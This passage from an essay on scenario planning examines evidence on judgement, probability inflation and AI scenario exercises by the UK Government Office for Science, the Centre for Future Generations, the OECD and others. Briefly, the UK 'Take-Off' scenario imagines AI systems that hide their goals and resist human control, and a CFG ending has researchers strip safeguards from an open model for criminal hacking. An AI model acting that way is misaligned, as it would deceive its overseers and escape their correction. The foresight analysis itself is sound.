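The program applies its tests during the search, so a chain that fails never becomes a scenario. Each action must serve the actor's aims, respond to another actor or prepare for a later action that does one of these. Events must connect with one another, and no two conditions may contradict each other. Something the organisation cares about must change, and the ending must differ from the expected future. That last rule excludes the ghost scenario, which both Unum and the university kept, but an analyst can switch off any rule.

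In the main case study, Abdelwahed and colleagues modelled relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as they stood on 1 January 2021. Polyscene took 8.4 seconds on a laptop to find eight outcomes, using chains of up to five events. Five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war in at least one outcome. Three of those five pairs had fought by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every outcome had fought by then.

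The program started with data that already marked seven of the 15 pairs as tense or hostile, and all five of its warring pairs came from those seven. Five pairs chosen at random from the seven would include all three wars 29 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for five chosen from all 15. Abdelwahed and colleagues also built the model after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test.

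Polyscene's stories were less accurate than their endings. In the scenario that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support and then threatens Russia. In a second case study, on shipping, Polyscene found a future in which container ships avoid the Suez Canal although it is open, as they did from December 2023. In its story, an accident blocks the canal and the authorities clear it, but the real cause was attacks on ships. A company that had prepared for an accident would not necessarily be ready for attacks.

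Polyscene also missed the European factories that stopped production in January 2024 because parts arrived late, since reaching that outcome takes more than five events. It could not have generated the case of a shipping company that moved cargo across Panama by rail during a drought, because the model had no railway. The program is fast once the model exists, but somebody has to write the model first, and the one for the six countries has 65 types of event. That effort makes most sense for an organisation that wants to repeat the exercise whenever conditions change.

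### Do fluent drafts hide weak ideas?

Abdelwahed and colleagues argue that a language model can't guarantee that its stories meet such tests, and cite research finding that these stories often contradict themselves. For someone choosing between mini-scenarios, the greater danger is a story that reads well. On the card for *Paid Help*, it was easy to see that the regulator had no reason for failing to act. A language model asked to expand the card might write that "after a long consultation, the regulator concluded that universities were best placed to respond". The sentence sounds fine but gives no reason for the decision. The team might then never have looked for one or found the court ruling on which the scenario now depends.

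One of UNSW's success stories shows how this could affect a decision. A manufacturer used AI to turn bland stories about its supply chain into a vivid account of a year-long geopolitical blockade, which finally persuaded executives to invest in local suppliers. They may well have been right to invest, but by this account the story's vividness persuaded them, and a model can write just as vividly about a blockade that could never happen.

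The reply is that quick drafts let a team try more ideas and feel less attached to each. One of UNSW's other clients, a not-for-profit organisation, started with a larger set from AI and refined it into a smaller one. But Wu's groups did not have more scenarios, though they had nearly twice as many drivers. None of these studies showed people the same flawed scenario as a card and as a polished narrative to see which version drew more objections, so the worry and the reply both remain largely untested.

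If a model can write eight full narratives in minutes, a team no longer needs mini-scenarios to save writing time, but they can still save time on checking what the model wrote. For example, if checking a mini-scenario takes 15 minutes and checking a full narrative takes two hours, a team that checks eight mini-scenarios and then three narratives spends eight hours, while checking eight narratives takes 16.

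What the team asks for, and when, also matters. Fazer used one prompt to make a description "more captivating" and another to get a second opinion, including reasons the future might not be plausible. The second is more useful at the card stage, when the team can still drop the scenario with little work lost. Unum asked for arguments on both sides of an assumption, with links to sources, which it then checked. The OECD's public-sector innovation observatory (OPSI) had people do the analysis and used the model only for writing. It still called the result "fast-food foresight" and told readers to expect lower quality.

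Before choosing its three scenarios, the university could ask a model for several causal paths to each of the eight combinations, and for the strongest objection to each path. After choosing, it could have the model write the narratives, then ask a colleague who has not seen the cards to list every event that each ending depends on. The team would compare each list with the matching card. If the narrative of *Paid Help* leaves out the court ruling, or relies on a subsidy that nobody discussed, the team has to correct the text or test the scenario again.

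## Does working this way improve judgement?

The university's team has chosen its drivers, tested eight combinations and checked its stories for missing events. It hopes to judge the future better than a team that spent the same hours in ordinary discussion. Better judgement could mean being less sure of a guess, noticing sooner that an old plan has stopped working, or making more accurate forecasts. A few experiments have measured effects like these, but most tested scenario planning as a whole or gave people scenarios that someone else had written. They therefore provide little evidence about choosing drivers or sketching mini-scenarios first.

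### What companies and reviewers report

*Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2001 study that linked companies' use of scenario planning to faster growth, higher returns on capital and higher profits. The paper also points out that stronger companies may be more likely to use scenarios, so their success may have come before the planning.

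In a 2013 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40 per cent of executives said scenario planning had little effectiveness. McKinsey thinks companies often get poor results because they use the method too rarely to become good at it. That may be true, but McKinsey, as a consultancy, has a commercial interest in this explanation.

*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful project with an unsuccessful one and concludes that interviews beforehand can help show whether an organisation is ready to listen. In one that isn't, people defend the failing strategy, put off the decision or pass it to someone else. With only two cases, though, many other differences between the projects could explain the result.

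Reviewers have found little good evidence in the large literature on scenarios. The European Environment Agency analysed 52 pieces of research that evaluated scenarios and still described a shortage of research on the influence of scenarios. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, judged the literature highly relevant to practice but weak in theory and method. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, say that most authors explain how to do scenario planning and assert that it works, but rarely show evidence for the features they recommend. Ranking drivers and writing mini-scenarios are two such features.

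### Experiments on confidence

People are often too sure of their estimates. Researchers measure this by asking people for ranges that they are, for example, 90 per cent certain contain the true answer. About ninety out of a hundred such ranges should contain it, but most people make their ranges too narrow and capture the answer much less often.

Paul Schoemaker, whose three checks the university applied to its drafts, reported four experiments on the effects of using scenarios in *Multiple scenario development* (1993). Two examined people's confidence ranges, and two examined whether their beliefs were consistent with each other. Phadnis and colleagues describe MBA students who estimated quantities such as profit margin or market share for a strategic issue they had chosen. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios.

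Schoemaker explained this as one bias offsetting another, in this case overconfidence. A vivid story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely, so people widen their ranges to include it. Suppose the university's registrar expects supervised work to count for 30 to 50 per cent of marks in 2032. After reading *Exams Anyway*, she might extend the range to 80 per cent. That would improve her forecast if her first range was too narrow. But wider ranges alone don't prove better judgement, because a range from zero to 100 per cent would always be right and would be useless.

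The experiments also had weaknesses. Phadnis and colleagues note that there was no control group. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, add that Schoemaker did not assign students to groups at random, and that some questions, such as how many medals would be won at an upcoming Olympics, had nothing to do with the students' work. They ran a similar experiment and did not get his result.

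An experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek in 1996 found the opposite effect. As Phadnis and colleagues summarise it, psychology undergraduates forecast matters such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. The two experiments differed in design and in how well the students knew the subject, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

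### Field experiments with transport experts

Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which wanted advice on investments such as highways, rail lines and ports over the next 30 years. The participants knew the subject, and included transport executives, company owners and government planners. The researchers had already written four scenarios using a two-axis grid, and each workshop used three or four of them.

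Each expert received one randomly assigned scenario, with a full narrative, charts and a video. In the morning, the experts discussed their own scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon, they saw all the scenarios and compared the votes. They gave their own recommendations on each investment before the workshop, after discussing their single scenario and at the end.

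Seeing several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident on average. At an ocean port, where they assessed 15 investments, their average confidence was 81.1 per cent before the workshop and 81.4 per cent after it. But they changed their recommendation or their confidence in about 70 per cent of cases, and the increases and decreases in confidence cancelled out.

Using a single scenario shifted experts' opinions towards investments that were useful in that scenario. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favourable 63 per cent of the time. For investments that the group had found wasteful, the figure was 31 per cent. The random assignment makes this result more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison. However, the experts had just voted on the same investments, and some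 may have matched their answers to their votes to be consistent.

At a third workshop, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting aside money and deciding later, the most flexible. After the experts had seen several scenarios, the share of choices for the least flexible strategy fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and the share for the second most flexible rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

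Many planners hope for greater flexibility, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The study had no control group, so a day of ordinary discussion might have had the same effect. The questionnaire also pointed out how flexible each strategy was, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The statistical test treated the 351 choices as independent, although each expert made 13 of them.

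Derbyshire and colleagues count the study as evidence against Schoemaker's explanation because it did not show the same effect on confidence. I wouldn't call it a direct test, because the transport experts rated their confidence in a recommendation rather than giving ranges for numbers.

### Framing and changing course

People also choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. A university might accept a plan that "keeps 80 per cent of marks secure" and reject one that "leaves 20 per cent of marks open to cheating". Psychologists call this framing bias. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias and had a more positive effect on the quality of decisions than traditional strategy tools did.

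Derbyshire and colleagues explain that the students were randomly assigned to a full scenario process, a partial one or a control group, which makes it easier to attribute the difference to the process. However, the students rated their own decisions, and people who have worked through a long procedure may feel that they chose well even if they didn't. Derbyshire and colleagues also doubt that the results apply to executives, who face messier problems than those in the experiment.

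A business game allows a stricter test because the researchers know which strategy wins. In *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), players had to abandon a strategy that had worked in earlier rounds. Those who had imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. Imagining different futures helped players less if they had been very successful with the old strategy.

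That limit matters because successful organisations often need the most help. Derbyshire and colleagues describe an earlier randomised experiment in which all participants had the same task, but some learned that their organisation had done well and others that it had done badly. Past success made people less willing to change strategy when conditions changed. A university that has relied on essays for decades without much trouble is in a similar position. It also can't play several rounds to see which strategy wins.

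### Why detail makes a story more believable

The main danger of working with stories follows from a simple rule of probability. If A and B are two events, the probability of both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The second factor can't be more than one, so A and B together can't be more probable than A alone or, by the same argument, than B alone. Each event added to a story therefore lowers the story's probability or leaves it unchanged.

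A story's probability falls quickly as it gains steps. If each step has a probability of 0.9, given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, after ten steps and about 0.12 after 20. For a ten-step story to have a probability of 0.9, each step would need a probability of about 0.99.

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments showing how easily people break this rule. In the best-known experiment, they described Linda, a woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. About 85 per cent of one group of students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. Critics reply that some people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer makes sense.

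Another of their experiments avoids that problem and is closer to scenario planning. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group, mostly professional analysts, how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, although an invasion was only one of the ways a break could happen. Nobody saw both versions, so nobody could have misread one by contrasting it with the other. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

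The same thing can happen with *Paid Help*. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will be capable and expensive in 2032 while universities still choose their own methods. If a court ruling is the cause in six out of ten of those futures, the version with the ruling has only a 6 per cent chance. Yet it will probably seem more likely than the outcomes alone, because the ruling explains why the regulator did nothing.

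The argument has a limit, because an ending can be more likely than any one detailed story that leads to it. Other stories may lead to the same ending. *AI 2027*, for example, is a detailed account of rapid AI progress. Critics who object that it relies on a long chain of steps have to show that its ending depends on that particular chain.

### When every future seems more likely

Working through a set of scenarios can also lead people to give probabilities that add up to too much. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political and economic forecasts for almost 20 years. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that the experts usually rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, and that the three ratings were supposed to add up to ten. In separate exercises, Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios for countries such as Canada and judge how likely each one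 was. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one, although the correct total can never exceed one.

The effect was greatest among "foxes", Tetlock's term for open-minded experts who draw on many ideas. He called experts who rely on one big theory "hedgehogs". Econlib (2006) describes the chapter on scenarios as an exception to the book's main finding that foxes predict better than hedgehogs. Foxes could more easily imagine how each story might come true, so they raised its probability without lowering the others enough to compensate.

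Suppose a member of the university's team gives the ghost scenario a 40 per cent chance, *Paid Help* 10 per cent, *Exams Anyway* 30 per cent and everything else 20 per cent. After reading the narratives one at a time, she changes these to 45, 30, 50 and 20, which add up to 145. Dividing each number by 1.45 brings the total back to 100. But *Paid Help* now has a 21 per cent chance, about twice what she originally gave it, although she has learned nothing new about computing or the courts.

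Some increase might be reasonable if the story revealed a path she had overlooked. In that case, she should be able to name the path and say which other futures have become less likely.

Whether the inflation does harm depends on how the university uses the scenarios. If the team only wants leaders to consider a future they have ignored, making it feel more likely may help. But if the university divides its building budget according to how likely each future seems, it could spend too much on the one with the best story.

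### What this means for mini-scenarios

Testing mini-scenarios before writing full ones should improve judgement, because the team assesses each scenario before a narrative has made it convincing. The team also writes fewer full scenarios, so it has fewer chances to be persuaded by a polished story.

Keeping a scenario short, though, offers only limited protection against overestimating its probability. In Tversky and Kahneman's study, the mention of an invasion of Poland took up less than a sentence and still raised people's estimates. The events on a card also cause one another, and causal links make a story more believable. Eight cards name more outcomes than three narratives do, so a team that judges each card separately may inflate the total probability even more.

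The team can check for this with its table of combinations. Each member privately divides 100 points among all eight rows before anyone writes a card, again after reading the cards, and once more after reading the narratives. Anyone who gives a row more points has to take them from another row and explain why. Many planners refuse to put probabilities on scenarios, but the team can keep these numbers to itself and out of the finished stories.

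If reading one scenario pulls people towards the investments that suit it, as the transport workshop results suggest, the estates department should not read only *Exams Anyway* while the teaching staff read only *Paid Help*. Dropping a mini-scenario would also remove its influence on the decision, so choosing which ones to keep needs as much care as the writing.

In two of the workshops, experts changed about 36 per cent of the judgements they had been most confident about, compared with 56 and 71 per cent of all judgements. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that scenarios may need a lot of detail, and strong arguments for how they could come about, to influence senior executives. But that detail may also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. This is a reason to use cards for choosing scenarios and full narratives for presenting them, although no experiment has tested this approach.

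### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of choosing drivers or of testing mini-scenarios. Meissner and Wulf came fairly close by having some groups complete only part of the scenario process, but they didn't compare groups that tested sketches before writing with groups that didn't. Frances O'Brien saw richer lists of factors after she had students brainstorm alone. However, Wright and colleagues explain that her course also moved from lectures to guided exercises and that students were urged to be more creative, so any of these changes could have helped.

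The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting team that Tetlock helped lead, gave people less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development, according to Collins in *Better forecasting*. The scenario training taught people to identify drivers, question assumptions, consider best and worst cases, and make their probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Collins says there is limited evidence that people can learn to overcome their biases, and calls this training a rare exception. But because these skills were taught together, we can't tell how much the work on drivers contributed.

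Some scholars doubt that experiments on single steps make sense. Derbyshire and colleagues quote the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, who argued in 1977 that a laboratory removes the complexity that shapes an organisation's decisions. They reply that doctors test treatments separately before testing them together, even when they expect the combination to work best, and that planners could do the same.

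A small first experiment could recruit volunteers online and show half of them a flawed scenario as a card and the other half the same scenario as a polished narrative. If the people with the card found more faults, that would support testing early. Derbyshire and colleagues favour online experiments for questions about particular parts of the process, but warn that such experiments leave out the group discussion that real projects depend on.

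A fuller trial would use teams with a real decision to make. Half would rank their drivers by importance and uncertainty, and half would choose them in open discussion. Within each half, some teams would write and test eight mini-scenarios before developing three of them, while the others would write three full scenarios from the start. All teams would get the same briefing and number of hours. Because every team takes part in both comparisons, 128 teams would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) of either step. Another 64 teams could discuss the decision without scenarios, to test whether scenarios help at all.

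The researchers would need several measures. Judges who did not know how a team had worked could count the contradictions in its final narratives. Each participant could privately assign probabilities to a complete list of outcomes, and the researchers could check whether the totals exceed 100 per cent. They should average these results by team, since members influence one another.

Scoring the participants' forecasts would show whether their judgement had become more accurate. The forecasting tournaments in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* covered more than 500 events and used the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. A forecast of 90 per cent would have scored 0.02. The university's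 team could forecast signposts due within two years, such as whether the regulator will open a consultation on supervised marks.

Teams that forecast accurately over two years may not be accurate about 2032. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that accuracy fell faster over time on topics where experts had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. They also propose that rival schools of thought agree on bets in advance and honour the results. Supporters and critics of mini-scenarios could similarly state before the trial which results would change their minds. For example, they could agree to conclude that mini-scenarios improve full scenarios but not judgement if teams that write them first produce more consistent stories but forecast no better.

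## How have drivers been combined to build AI scenarios?

In 2023, as the UK prepared to host an international summit on AI safety, its Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wanted scenarios for AI in 2030 that departments could use to test their policies. It began with 27 uncertainties and ended with five scenarios. It followed much the same steps as the university, but with advice from more than 70 experts.

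### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes four stages. In the first, the team found the 27 uncertainties (the published table lists 28) through desk research and workshops, and grouped them into five clusters: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. In the second, the team gave each cluster two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. GO-Science admits that two outcomes per cluster are unrealistically few, but this limit kept the number of combinations to 2⁵ = 32.

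The team then checked every pair of outcomes and dropped combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Ruling out as few as four of the 40 pairs can leave exactly 13 combinations. The methodology chapter doesn't name the pairs that failed, so a reader can't check whether one disputed judgement removed an important future. Experts voted on the 13 to help find five that were diverse and interesting. The team wrote full narratives only after this selection.

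None of the scenarios includes new action by the UK government, for the same reason that the university left its own exam policy off its list of drivers. A department can then add its own policy to each scenario and ask what would change. GO-Science also left out futures that were mostly favourable, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action.

Each cluster combines four to seven uncertainties, so some outcomes tie together things that can change separately. On the scale for use, "higher use" means that AI is part of daily life and the public feels positive about it, while "lower use" means that people use it less and feel negative about it. Neither end fits a country where people use AI all day and dislike it. One of the final scenarios, *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, comes close to this, with companies deploying AI across many sectors and facing a strong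 public backlash. It scores 3 out of 5 for use, but the same score could describe moderate use and no strong feelings. The hardware chain has the same problem, because it puts "growing" and "stable" at one end of a line.

### What the five scenarios cover

GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on the five drivers.

| Driver | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
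|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Open access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Global cooperation never scores above 3 in the scenarios. GO-Science nevertheless concludes from them that stronger international collaboration is a "low regret" policy, because problems are harder to manage when countries' measures are not global. That may well be true, but the set has no high-cooperation scenario for comparison. Such a scenario could still be unfavourable if, for example, governments agreed on safety rules while AI put millions of people out of work.

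The table also has no scenario that combines open access with high safety. Safety scores 1 and 2 in the two scenarios with open access, and 4 or 5 in the three with tightly controlled access. GO-Science asks policymakers to weigh the benefits of open models against their risks, but policymakers who use these five scenarios to do so will see open access only alongside low safety. Experts who vote on scenarios one by one can easily miss such a pattern, because it appears only when the chosen scenarios are compared.

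The team rewrote the set in June 2026. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats AI's effect on jobs and how widely people use AI as separate drivers, for a total of six. With two outcomes each, these would produce 64 combinations, but the methodology chapter gives sifting and voting numbers only for the first set.

GO-Science added one new scenario, *Augmented Growth*, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It scores 5 for global cooperation, but the top of the scale now describes weaker cooperation than it did in the first edition. There, countries at that end shared resources and aligned their regulations, and the world had less conflict. In the second edition, they still compete and build military AI, but agree on shared standards for governing it. Even in *Augmented Growth*, some countries comply only partly. The set still has no scenario with cooperation as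 strong as the first edition's definition.

*Take-Off*, another scenario in the new set, combines restricted access with poor safety. The United States controls access to the most capable systems, which hide their goals and resist human control. No scenario yet combines wide access with high security. The update also dropped the useful combination of high capability and low use found in the first edition's *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. In the new scenarios, people generally use AI more as it becomes more capable, although GO-Science acknowledges that law, culture or limited access could prevent this.

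The new set has two scenarios in which AI progress slows, two in which it continues and one in which it takes off. Both slow-progress scenarios score 1 for capability, but labour displacement scores 1 in *Slow Burn* and 3 in *Open Frontier*. This makes it easier for an employment department to see that slow progress would not guarantee few job losses.

### Nine drivers and 512 combinations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a longer list of drivers for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, which it completed in April 2025. CFG reports starting with 25 drivers that could change major decisions about AI, although its tables list 22. It kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible.

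CFG dropped ten drivers because they were too far "upstream", meaning they mattered mainly through their effects on the core nine. A shortage of chips, for example, would slow AI progress. It dropped three more as "downstream"; job losses, for example, depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. Godet's structural analysis would instead favour many upstream drivers, because they have high influence and low dependence. CFG's choice suits policymakers who need to prepare for an arms race however it starts. A dropped driver can still return as an event. A Chinese move against Taiwan is not one of the nine drivers, but an invasion of Taiwan disrupts supply chains in the ending called *Hot War*.

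Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question, often with a numerical threshold. AI research counts as automated if AI agents can make the whole research and development process at least three times faster. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, count as powerful if at least one took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train. Analysts are more likely to agree about thresholds like these than about GO-Science's "higher capability". The thresholds can also serve as signposts.

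Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team looked for pairs and triplets of outcomes to exclude, and published four:

1. AI research is not automated, and nobody has a method of scalable alignment, which would make AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work. CFG considered alignment less important in these futures.
2. One developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the US lead over China is narrow, and there is no multilateral safety agreement. CFG thought these could not all be true.
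3. Powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. CFG found futures with misuse more relevant to policy.
4. The US and China are in an AI arms race, but AI research is not automated. CFG considered this unrealistic.

Together these rules leave 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations. The first and fourth rules both involve automated research, so their three drivers must be counted together. If research is automated, the alignment and arms-race questions can each have either answer, which gives four possibilities. If it isn't, only one possibility remains, which makes five out of eight. The second rule allows seven of the eight possibilities for its three drivers, and the third allows three of the four for its two. No rule restricts the last driver, whether AI agents are economically useful, so it has two possibilities.

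Readers can find problems in some of the rules only because CFG published them. The printed code for the third rule sets "guardrails against misuse" to 0, meaning the guardrails fail. Taken literally, the code would remove the misuse futures that CFG wanted and keep the ones CFG meant to drop. The intended rule would also leave 210 combinations, but different ones.

The first rule excludes futures with neither automated research nor a method of scalable alignment, although that combination was true when CFG began its work. This leaves only slow futures in which someone has solved scalable alignment. If alignment doesn't matter in slow futures, the team could treat the two alignment outcomes as one instead of deleting one of them.

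The second rule depends on what "narrow" means. CFG defines a narrow US lead as less than a year in its table, but as at least a year in its explanation of the rule. Only the first definition conflicts with an American developer being a year ahead of everyone. Even under that definition, the rule also removes futures in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead, because the leading American company is then less than a year ahead of China's.

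The rules cut the list by a factor of about 2.4. The team then cut it by a factor of 21, from 210 combinations to ten, by using judgement to group similar ones. One group, for example, had automated research, a narrow US lead and no multilateral agreement, which fit 24 of the 210 combinations. The team asked whether changing another driver, such as alignment, would alter what the scenario meant for decisions. If not, it treated the variations as one story. The university also grouped its combinations by what it would do in each, but it had only eight, so anyone could check them all. CFG acknowledges that its grouping lost some finer variations.

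### What changed after the experts read the drafts

CFG wrote the ten stories year by year and sent the first drafts to outside experts in September 2024. The group eventually had 20 members, none of whom worked directly for industry. In the arms-race drafts, the team assumed that competition between governments would lead to acute conflict. Some of the feedback suggested that rivals might act more cautiously and settle into a long period of division. CFG considered both futures important for policy, so it gave the arms-race scenario two endings.

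The experts had in effect found a missing driver. None of the nine questions covers whether an arms race turns into war, so both endings could come from the same combination, and further work on the table could not have separated them. The experts might have raised the same objection to a card reading "the race leads to war" before anyone wrote the full story, though they may have needed the story to see that the step was doubtful.

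CFG's *The future of AI* introduces its five finished scenarios, each with two endings, using just two variables: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. A team can therefore use many drivers to find its scenarios and still explain them with something close to a two-axis grid.

*Plateau*, the slowest of the five, branches into different endings in 2027, when a fictional company called FrontierAI completes an enormous training run. In *A bright winter*, the new system disappoints, investors leave, and people get used to cheaper, more modest AI. In *Decentralised mayhem*, the system works well and another company releases a similar one openly. A group of researchers removes the open system's safeguards, and criminals use the altered versions for automated hacking.

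That second ending depends on a technical breakthrough that the scenario's stated assumptions seem to rule out. FrontierAI's system becomes reliable over longer tasks, but one assumption is that AI agents still struggle with long, complex tasks because of fundamental limitations. A colleague who listed the story's events and compared them with a card, as suggested for the university, would probably notice the conflict.

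### Choosing scenarios from experts' forecasts

Kilian and colleagues had far more combinations to reduce in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control*. Their 14 drivers had 47 outcomes in total, which make 15,116,544 combinations. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI risk, summarises their method in a review of AI scenario planning.

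Experts forecast each driver, and a computer found the four scenarios that best represented the clusters in their answers. Two of the scenarios are called "balancing act" and "accelerating change". Unlike removing contradictions, this process is likely to leave out a consistent combination that no expert expects, because that combination is far from any cluster.

Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios are only as useful for prediction as the forecasts behind them. It also quotes the organisers of a large survey of AI experts, who warned that respondents disagreed widely and that their answers changed with the wording of the questions. The four scenarios could still help an organisation check whether its own ghost scenario is unusual, but they are less suited to finding a future that experts have overlooked.

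In *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, Clarke and colleagues diagram how 26 drivers affect the chance of an existential catastrophe, directly or through one another. They don't select combinations of drivers. Instead, a user can change one driver to represent a policy and trace the effects. Convergence Analysis considers the method fragile because the diagram needs a lot of careful work before anyone can use it and is unlikely to capture such complex and unfamiliar causes accurately.

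### Using one driver

The economist Anton Korinek built three scenarios from a single driver, the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental tasks people can. His article *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, presents the scenarios as business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five. In his slides from the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), he gives each scenario a probability of more than 10 per cent.

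A single driver suits Korinek's question of what AI will do to workers. He describes a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and expects that with AGI the economy would grow faster but workers would lose the race. If he is right, a finance ministry should first ask when AGI might arrive. But his three scenarios don't distinguish a future in which one company owns the best AI from one in which many do, and the ministry might want different taxes in each.

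In a speech to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the financial system, Korinek (2025) used only the early outcome, asking what the audience's organisations should do now if they knew that AGI would arrive within one to five years. The question can expose a lack of preparation, but it doesn't test what the preparations would cost if AGI came much later. In December 2025, the IMF and the University of Virginia research initiative where Korinek works ran an exercise that again used several futures. The IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI* compares policies across scenarios for how AI spreads through the economy.

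### Judging drivers separately

Hua and Belfield studied how well the European Union could enforce competition law as AI develops. According to Convergence Analysis, they used three possible outcomes for each of four drivers: the most important inputs to AI, the speed of development, AI's capability and the number of leading developers. A fifth driver, with six outcomes, covered whether those developers were companies or states and whether they competed or cooperated. The outcomes can be combined in 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 ways, but Hua and Belfield judged the law against each driver separately, which requires only 18 assessments.

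Assessing each outcome separately saves a great deal of work but misses effects that depend on two drivers together. Slow enforcement might matter little while many companies compete, but a great deal if one is pulling away from the rest. In an example from Convergence Analysis, people might prefer AGI to arrive later and AI to be easy to make safe, but if safety turns out to be easy, they may want AGI sooner. A middle course is to assess pairs of outcomes. Hua and Belfield's drivers have 126 pairs, compared with 18 single outcomes and 486 full combinations. A team could examine all the pairs in a few days and then study only the combinations in which the pairs interact strongly.

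### One pace of progress, with variations

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also built its scenarios around one main driver. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They score AI in each future from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level, on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation.

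Nine abilities with five levels each could produce 5⁹ = 1,953,125 profiles. Hobbs and colleagues need only four main scenarios because they assume that the abilities keep improving at roughly their current rates relative to one another. They relax this assumption in eight variants, two for each scenario. In "Simple Robots", a variant of the slower-progress scenario, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence score 3 instead of 2, and the other scores stay the same. A small team could do the same by writing a few main scenarios and changing one or two things in each, much as the university could break the assumptions in its ghost scenario.

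The paper also gives arguments for and against its scenarios. Progress might stall if making models larger stops improving them much, just as passenger aircraft stopped getting faster after about 1960. But researchers have regularly found better algorithms, and larger models would still bring some improvement even if the returns weakened. The arguments against a scenario help readers decide whether to include it in their own set.

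Its descriptions of how each scenario comes about are less useful for testing a decision. In "Progress Stalls", the cause could be technical limits, a fall in investment, public caution or government policy. A minister would probably respond differently to a collapse in investment than to a technical limit when funding is still plentiful, so for that minister the scenario contains several mini-scenarios that end with the same level of AI. The level it suggests for 2030 was also out of date almost at once. It has AI completing programming tasks of about four hours with a 50% success rate, whereas GO-Science cites a measurement of about 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper.

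The OECD's pace-based scenarios resemble the three rates of progress in the new UK set. This agreement is less reassuring because the teams working on AI scenarios were not independent, and it may partly reflect a shared outlook. Hobbs and Docherty had advised CFG on its scenarios, and CFG took the UK's use of morphological analysis as support for its own choice of method.

### When topics take the place of drivers

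Researchers can also use software to find scenario topics without asking experts, though the results depend on what they search. Costa and Aparicio (2025), in *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, searched a database of academic papers and used software to sort the results into six topics. They rated the topics for impact and uncertainty and kept three: AI and digital education, renewable energy, and financial markets.

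These are parts of society that AI might affect, but they include little of what will shape AI itself, such as how capable it becomes or who controls it. The four scenarios include "Technological Stagnation" and "Economic Downturn", so technology and the economy are central to the stories even though neither was one of the three chosen topics. If Costa and Aparicio had started with a particular decision, they could have asked which forces would change it and used those as drivers.

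### Does AI have too many uncertainties?

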